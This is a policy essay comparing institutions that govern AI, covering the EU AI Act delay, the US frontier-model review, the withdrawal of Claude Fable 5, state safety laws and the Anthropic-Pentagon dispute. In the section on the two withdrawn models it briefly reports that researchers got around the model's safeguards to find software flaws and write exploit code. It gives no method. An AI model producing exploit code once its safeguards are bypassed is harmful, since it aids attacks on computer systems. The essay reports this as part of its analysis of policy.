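The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. According to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025), experts and members of the European Parliament regretted the retreat from rules the EU had adopted only the year before.

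The Commission wanted the length of the delay to depend on when technical standards and other support were ready. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Parliament approved the law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the member states gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

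The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives most stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and lending, 16 more months, until 2 December 2027. AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, gets another year, until 2 August 2028.

Legislators said they did not want to reduce protection and gave practical reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, many countries had not set up the authorities that would enforce the Act, and complying had become more expensive than expected. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, the policy analyst Laura Caroli argues that the missing authorities were the bigger problem. The law could have applied without the standards, because companies can show in other ways that they comply, but it could not have applied without authorities to enforce it.

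The main duties survived, but the regulation changed more than the dates:

- AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component, so fewer products are high-risk.
- Employers must support their staff in learning about AI, where they previously had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.
- Machinery moves out of most of the AI Act. The Commission must write comparable requirements into machinery law by August 2028.
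- More companies may use sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary.

An exemption for older products makes the delay matter more. If a company sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could escape duties that would have applied under the original date. Software companies update their products often, so many products will eventually lose the exemption, but the exemption gives companies a reason to put off improvements.

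### The ban on "nudifier" apps

The same regulation bans AI that makes realistic sexual or nude images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers apps designed for this purpose, as well as general image generators that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make such images and whose providers have not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. It is also illegal to deliberately use any AI tool to make such images.

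In the regulation's preamble, legislators justified the ban using the Charter's test. They accepted that the ban limits freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, but considered it proportionate because it protects dignity, privacy and children. The ban does not cover cartoons, images made with the person's consent, or medical uses. Legislators did not try to show that the harm to victims exceeded the value of the apps to their users.

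This reasoning fits Eidenmüller's account of a humanistic society, but the result does not prove him right, because a welfarist would probably also ban apps that do great harm and little good. The United States, despite its reliance on cost-benefit analysis, made it a crime in 2025 to publish such images without consent. A use that raises total welfare but offends dignity would be a much better test of whether values determine the law.

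### Are the changes cosmetic?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), although she praises the ban on nudifier apps. She thinks the AI Act's problems lie in its design. The same technical standards are supposed to work in hospitals, schools and police stations, and too few testing bodies are qualified to check a product under several EU laws at once. Companies that test a product under a regulator's supervision are safe from fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith, but they can still be sued for any harm, and she doubts many will volunteer.

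Raposo is right that postponing a deadline does not produce a missing standard. With fixed dates, companies could face the same uncertainty in December 2027, or legislators might have to postpone the duties again. She also argues that complicated rules favour companies with enough lawyers and money to deal with them, so such rules may not protect people's rights any better than simple ones.

But the delay matters to people whom the duties would have protected. An applicant whom biased software rejects in 2026 cannot rely on safeguards that start in 2027. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, argues in *The AI Omnibus* that legislators should never have reopened the Act before some of its main safeguards applied, and that simplification became a way to deregulate. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry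 was also dissatisfied, because it thought the EU's wider deregulation programme was too slow.

The episode is mixed evidence for Eidenmüller's thesis. Europeans' basic values are very unlikely to have changed in the two years after the EU adopted the Act, so something else must explain the delay. Yet the bans, the high-risk category and the duty of human oversight all remain. Values may influence which uses a society restricts, while money and administrative problems determine how soon and how firmly it restricts them.

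### What opinion surveys measure

If AI laws followed public feeling, the countries with the most worried populations would have the strictest laws. Diego-Rosell (2026) reports in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* that when Gallup surveyed 37 countries, people in Western countries were especially worried about AI.

Europe, with its strict law, fits this pattern, but the United States does not. In polls, Americans are regularly more concerned than excited about AI, yet Congress has passed no general law restricting it.

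Survey results also depend on what people are asked. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found excitement and nervousness almost equally common worldwide, and often in the same people. The Pew Research Center also surveyed 37 countries, but asked about the economy. Lippert (2026), in *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, describes widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality. These findings are compatible, because people can enjoy using AI and still expect it to put others out of work.

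Answers to these questions don't show whether people are utilitarians. A utilitarian who expects AI to put millions out of work will be nervous about it, and a Kantian who expects it to cure diseases may be excited. To measure values, a survey would have to describe an AI system that does more good than harm but violates somebody's rights, and ask whether the law should allow it.

### Rival explanations

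Industry interests explain some details of the European law better than values do. Europe has a large machinery industry, and machinery received one of the biggest exemptions, while hiring software stayed within the Act. De Gregorio and Ruschemeier argue that the Commission accepted the technology industry's claim that regulation holds Europe back, which succeeds partly because harm from AI is hard to prove. But they point out that the EU is still expanding its digital rules in other areas, which industry lobbying alone would not explain. Jean Monnet Saar, a European law site, attributes the amendments to both a political demand for less regulation and specific problems that companies and others raised in workshops.

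Competition between states also played a part, as Eidenmüller predicted. Arba Kokalari, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators, said Europe had to promote innovation and support start-ups to become an "AI continent". But competition does not always weaken laws. If complying with a country's rules costs an AI company €10 million, the company will pay to enter a market where it expects to earn €200 million, but not one where it expects to earn €5 million. A large market can therefore be strict and still attract companies, which may follow its rules elsewhere to avoid making two versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect". South Korea's law also singles out risky uses, so European ideas seem to have spread even while Europe was delaying its own rules.

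If this is right, places with small populations should face the most pressure to be permissive. Montana, with about 1.1 million people, and Utah, with about 3.5 million, fit this pattern, but two states are weak evidence.

Distrust could make people either more or less supportive of strict AI laws. People who distrust officials may not want them to license AI, but people who distrust companies may want somebody to control them. The economists Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer found in 2010 that countries where people trust each other less tend to have more regulation, and that people there want more of it even if they consider their government corrupt. The United States fits this pattern poorly, since Americans' low trust in one another and in the federal government has not produced strict federal rules on AI.

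Accidents and scandals help explain when laws change. The Commission's original proposal did not ban nudifier apps. Over the next two months, users of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, made large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some of children, and a ban became one of Parliament's main demands. But the same event can lead to different laws. After the Fukushima accident, Germany shut eight of its 17 reactors while France kept its own running, so a country's values or interests must affect how it reacts.

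Interests may also explain why states fail to agree. Russia and the United States both resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, and their shared interest in such weapons explains this more simply than a shared philosophy would. States with different traditions can agree if a treaty leaves the hardest choices to each of them. The EU, Britain and the United States all signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in 2024, which lets each party decide how to apply its principles to private companies.

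### Evidence that would confirm or refute the thesis

Researchers could measure values and then compare laws. In 2020 Edmond Awad and colleagues published the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Willingness to do so varied considerably between countries. Lawyers in each country could then say how safe a driverless car must be, whether courts hold people and machines to the same standard of care, and who pays after an accident.

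Eidenmüller's thesis predicts that countries more willing to sacrifice one person to save several will allow self-driving cars sooner and be more willing to hold people and machines to the same standard. It predicts that countries will differ much less over who pays for harm, because he thinks strict liability suits both utilitarians and Kantians. The thesis would be strongly supported if this pattern held among countries with similar AI industries, incomes and levels of trust. It would be wrong if the size of a country's AI industry predicted its laws and its people's values did not.

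Separating these causes would be hard with only 42 countries, since rich Western countries have much else in common. Changes over time could help. Values explain little if laws change sharply whenever a new party takes office or an AI company threatens to leave, while people's answers to the dilemmas stay the same.

The EU's new deadline will be another test. If the standards and national authorities are ready by December 2027 and legislators still postpone the duties, unreadiness will no longer plausibly explain the delay, and competition or lobbying will be a likelier cause. If the duties start on time despite pressure from companies and looser laws abroad, that will strengthen Eidenmüller's argument that Europe's values limit how far it will follow other states.

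## Which institutions decide, and how well

People who agree on how strictly to control AI can still disagree about who should control it. The European Union needed a proposal from the Commission, a vote in Parliament and the consent of the member states to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent a letter that took two of the world's most advanced AI models off the market.

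The American legal scholar Neil Komesar argued in *Imperfect Alternatives* (1994) that choosing which institution decides matters as much as choosing goals. Markets, politics and courts are all complicated and make mistakes, so showing that one would handle a problem badly proves little until somebody shows that another would handle it better. A critic of licensing may be right that officials are slow to approve AI products, but if she would rather let injured people sue, she has to show that courts would do less harm.

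Four tests help with the comparison:

- Knowledge: can the people deciding find out what the AI does and what others stand to gain or lose from it?
- Speed: can they act before the harm happens, and reverse a mistake quickly?
- Accountability: do they have to give reasons, and can the people affected remove or overrule them?
- Resistance to capture: can they avoid serving a company, an industry or a politician at everybody else's expense?

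Komesar traces much of the last problem to who finds it worthwhile to take part. Suppose a rule would cost 100 million people $2 each and earn one company $150 million. The rule does more harm than good, but the company will hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write to a legislator about $2. Conversely, an angry majority can outvote a small group that has much more to lose.

The table applies the tests roughly to seven recent decisions.

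| Who decided | What | Knowledge | Speed | Accountability | Resistance to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | EU delay of high-risk duties | Fair | Eight months | Recorded votes | Machinery makers won an exemption |
| Agency | US withdrawal of two AI models | Access to secret intelligence | Three days after release | No published reasons | Exposed to presidential pressure |
| Courts | Rulings on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic | Mostly what the parties present | Five to six months | Written reasons and appeals | Strong, as judges serve for life |
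| Local government | Minneapolis vote on monitors in driverless taxis | Good on local streets and jobs | Weeks | Close to voters | Lobbied by drivers and Waymo |
| Voters | Limits on data centres | Good on local costs | Tied to election dates | They answer to nobody | Heavy spending failed to sway them |
| Company | Anthropic's limits on military use | Best on its own model | Immediate | Mainly to owners and customers | It has its own interests |
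| International body | UN talks on autonomous weapons | Military and legal experts | Over a decade | Indirect, through governments | One government can block a deal |

The tests often conflict. The Commerce Department could act in three days because it did not hold a hearing, publish its reasons or wait for a vote.

### A review that companies may refuse

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding ways to break into computers. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a voluntary review of "covered frontier models", meaning those whose hacking abilities exceed a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide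 which models qualify. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and officials help to choose those partners.

The order says that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing. Just Security, a legal commentary site, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. A voluntary scheme avoids this problem, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that major developers might decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to find the dangers.

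Industry seems to have influenced the length of the review. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14. The final figure was 30, almost four-fifths of the way from 90 to 14. This doesn't prove regulatory capture, because a shorter review also gets useful models to hospitals and software engineers sooner. But the government published no estimate of how many dangers reviewers would miss with 60 fewer days.

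### Two models withdrawn

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave selected partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* describes the ban as the first known use of export controls of its kind.

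The government's letter did not give specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a filter that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

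Anthropic reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the ban prevented very little, because an attacker could have used a different model. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But the government has not published evidence against it, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew something the company did not.

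The case still shows why a government might want an agency to have such a power. If Fable 5 really had let criminals shut down power grids, three days would have been far better than the months a court or legislature needs. *Statement on the US government directive* accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set by statute.

### Voluntary in name

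On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials had begun choosing which companies got early access to the newest models, a choice developers had previously made themselves.

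Adam Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare. He works at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, which published his full argument as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step created a licence, but argues that after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, any other developer could expect similar treatment if it refused a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion from a position much friendlier to industry.

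A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases. But according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The best evidence that the review is voluntary would be a developer that refused it, released a powerful model and suffered no penalty. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky.

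The government finished the detailed rules in early August but did not publish them. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that they cover only closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempt American models that anyone can download. The exemption helps innovation but is an odd choice for safety, because a company can switch off a closed model but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have copied. It is easier to defend as long as downloadable models are less capable than closed ones.

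Secret rules also make favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines a president who lets his own party, but not the other, use a new model before an election. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* raises the suspicion that the government acted against Fable 5 partly because of an earlier quarrel with Anthropic. Nobody has proved this, but a published standard would have made the suspicion easier to test.

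Conner would let the executive temporarily restrict a model as long as it disclosed the restriction, courts could review it and Congress could overrule it. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building free-speech protections into any licence for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These conditions would slow officials only slightly if they applied after an emergency order rather than before it.

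### Drafts in Congress and laws in the states

Congress could replace this improvised system with a statute. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page draft that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, such as a model that could kill or injure more than 50 people. Breaking the rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. At that maximum, a full year of violations would cost a company that earns $500 million a year almost three-quarters of its revenue, but one that earns $30 billion only about 1%.

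For three years, the draft would also preempt, or override, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use AI. A document from Trahan's office says the bill would "federalize" the safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still enforce the standards, according to the document, but state legislatures would in effect be unable to change them.

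The three state laws are fairly similar. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

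In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a stricter bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report from September, before the senators had published a text. The bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, which matters because whoever tests a model controls most of the information needed to decide whether to block it.

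The federal government has also opposed state rules in court. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. From January they can investigate the administration, bargain over spending and block the president's nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). They could therefore demand the unpublished review rules even if they never pass an AI law.

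Passing a bill in Congress will still take Republican votes. The day after the midterms, Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes, and as many as 261 in the House. Trump can also still veto bills, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. To override a veto, Democrats with those numbers would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

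Even so, a deal is possible. The Senate draft would free developers from state laws in return for letting the federal government block their models, so each side would get something it wants. Hashim predicts that Congress will pass a law on the most advanced models in early 2027 and that Trump might sign it. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, urges her party not to wait for the 2028 presidential election. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also think a federal standard is possible but expect the patchwork of state laws to survive.

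Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) summarises a warning from the journalist Casey Newton, who recalls that Congress debated social media for years after 2016 without meaningfully regulating it. Judges and juries did most of the regulating instead. If the same happens with AI, a ban on state laws would leave little to constrain it except lawsuits and the president's discretion.

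### A company sets limits for an army

Companies also make rules through the terms on which they sell AI. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In the dispute that followed, it insisted that nobody should use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes". When talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, which restricted the use of Claude by the armed forces and their contractors.

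Anthropic knows better than a general how often Claude makes mistakes, so it has good reason to warn against using the model to select targets. That knowledge is less relevant to surveillance, where the main question is how much privacy citizens should have. The Pentagon can argue that elected legislators should answer such questions, and that a private company should not be able to veto what the law allows. But the law may allow something only because legislators have not yet considered it. Governments are still arguing at the UN over whether to restrict autonomous weapons.

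A company's limits also bind only its own customers. Conner notes that OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI for the Pentagon's classified systems one day after the government moved against Anthropic. If another supplier accepts fewer limits, the first company's limits may leave the public no better protected.

The dispute produced two opposite rulings because the Pentagon had used two separate legal powers. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her as saying that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She noted that the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which did not fit a genuine fear of sabotage.

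A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider the continued use of Claude in its systems a security risk. At a hearing in May, the same two judges had questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026)).

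Shaffer (2017), in *Comparative Institutional Analysis and a New Legal Realism*, follows Komesar in arguing that judges should compare an agency's defects with their own when deciding how far to defer to it. Judges know little about military software, so they have reason to defer on whether Claude is reliable enough for a given system. They are much better placed to notice when officials' behaviour contradicts their stated reasons, as Judge Lin did. If they deferred on that point too, the Pentagon would be deciding a dispute to which it is a party.

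### Voters and data centres

AI runs in data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and often water. According to Newton, voters in at least 38 American jurisdictions approved bans or restrictions on data centres on 3 November 2026. Groups that favour AI, and Musk, who spent nearly half a billion dollars on the elections, got almost nothing in return. Voters resisted capture by special interests better than Congress usually does.

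Voters are also likely to know more than a distant official about noise, traffic and electricity bills in their own town. But they have little reason to count benefits to people elsewhere. Suppose a data centre would cost each of a town's 20,000 households $100 a year, or $2 million in total, and bring people elsewhere $10 million a year in benefits. The town will probably vote against it, although a welfarist would build it. The company could change the result by offering each household $150 a year, which would cost $3 million and leave everyone better off.

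If only one town refuses, the company can build in another, so the vote moves the harm without reducing it. But if many places refuse at once, local votes about land and water might slow AI across the country, even though nobody asked those voters whether AI should slow down. Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity.

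Restrictions on data centres are also a crude way to control what AI does. A ban holds back a program that finds tumours as much as one that writes fraudulent emails. A law on dangerous uses would control them better, but local voters can seldom pass one.

### The case for one national rule

An AI model that helps criminals attack computers can harm people in all 50 states, wherever its developer is based. No state can protect its residents from such a model if another state allows its release and criminals can get it. A national government has secret intelligence and can hire enough specialists to test the most advanced models, while 50 state offices would compete for the same few experts.

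There is also a democratic argument. A strict California law can affect users throughout the country, much as EU rules spread abroad through the Brussels effect, but about eight in nine Americans live elsewhere and have no vote on it.

Developers stress the cost of following many different laws. If each state's law cost a developer $1 million a year, 50 of them would cost $50 million, which is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 0.2% for one that earns $25 billion. Only three states have such laws, and those in California and New York exempt smaller companies from their main duties, so cost is so far a weak argument for overriding them. The argument is stronger for rules on ordinary uses of AI, which can apply to a firm with ten employees.

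### The case for many local rules

When nobody knows which rule is best, states can try several and copy whatever works. Suppose Congress has a 70% chance of choosing a good rule for hiring software and keeps its choice for ten years. Ten states each have only a 60% chance, but those that choose badly copy a better rule after two years. People can expect to spend three of the ten years under a bad rule if Congress decides, but less than one if the states do.

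Congress is the better choice on the same numbers if a single lax state endangers everybody. There is a more than 99% chance that at least one of the ten states chooses badly at first, compared with 30% for Congress. So the choice between national and local rules depends mainly on whether the harm crosses borders. An unfair rejection by hiring software mostly affects one applicant and one employer, whereas a cyberattack can spread anywhere.

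States also act when Congress does not. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the Obernolte-Trahan draft would turn the present floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". He would leave states free to respond to harms that Congress has not foreseen. AI models improve so much in three years that a rule written at the start may miss the main danger at the end.

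The draft's line between development and use fits the argument about borders quite well. It would make the training of advanced models a national matter and leave hiring software and driverless taxis to the states. Its effect on safety would depend on how strict the federal rules are, because overriding state laws without replacing them creates a permissive regime. Congress could instead set a minimum standard and let states exceed it. Developers would lose the single rulebook they want, but people in a state that distrusts the federal standard would not have to wait three years for better protection.

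### Checking an institution's record

Shaffer (2013) argues that comparing institutions is empty without evidence of how real ones work. Governments collect little of this evidence about AI. Each time the Commerce Department restricts a model, it could record what harm it expects, how likely that harm is and whether other models could also cause it. An independent inspector with security clearance could check these predictions a year later and publish the results without revealing secrets. If most restricted models turned out to give criminals no new abilities, the department would be too strict or badly informed.

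The inspector would also need to count the dangerous models that the department had allowed, because an agency that blocks everything never allows one. How quickly an institution corrects an error also matters. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, while Anthropic waited about five months for a final ruling on the first of the Pentagon's two designations.

Officials could test for favouritism by giving two groups of reviewers the same report of a weakness in a model, but showing only one group the developer's name. If the developer had quarrelled with the president and the reviewers who saw its name recommended harsher action than those who didn't, the process would be unfair, even if each decision looked reasonable by itself.

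Researchers could compare towns that narrowly voted to accept a data centre with towns that narrowly rejected one. The two groups are probably similar, so later differences in electricity bills, tax revenue and air quality would show whether voters had judged the local effects correctly. Researchers would need many such votes, and they would have to look for harm that the rejected projects had caused in other towns.

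State laws on the most advanced models are harder to compare, because people in Illinois and Ohio use the same Claude and ChatGPT. The Illinois audits may help from 2028. If auditors regularly find serious risks that developers left out of the reports they file in California and New York, the public is not learning enough from those reports, and Congress or the other states would have good reason to require audits too.
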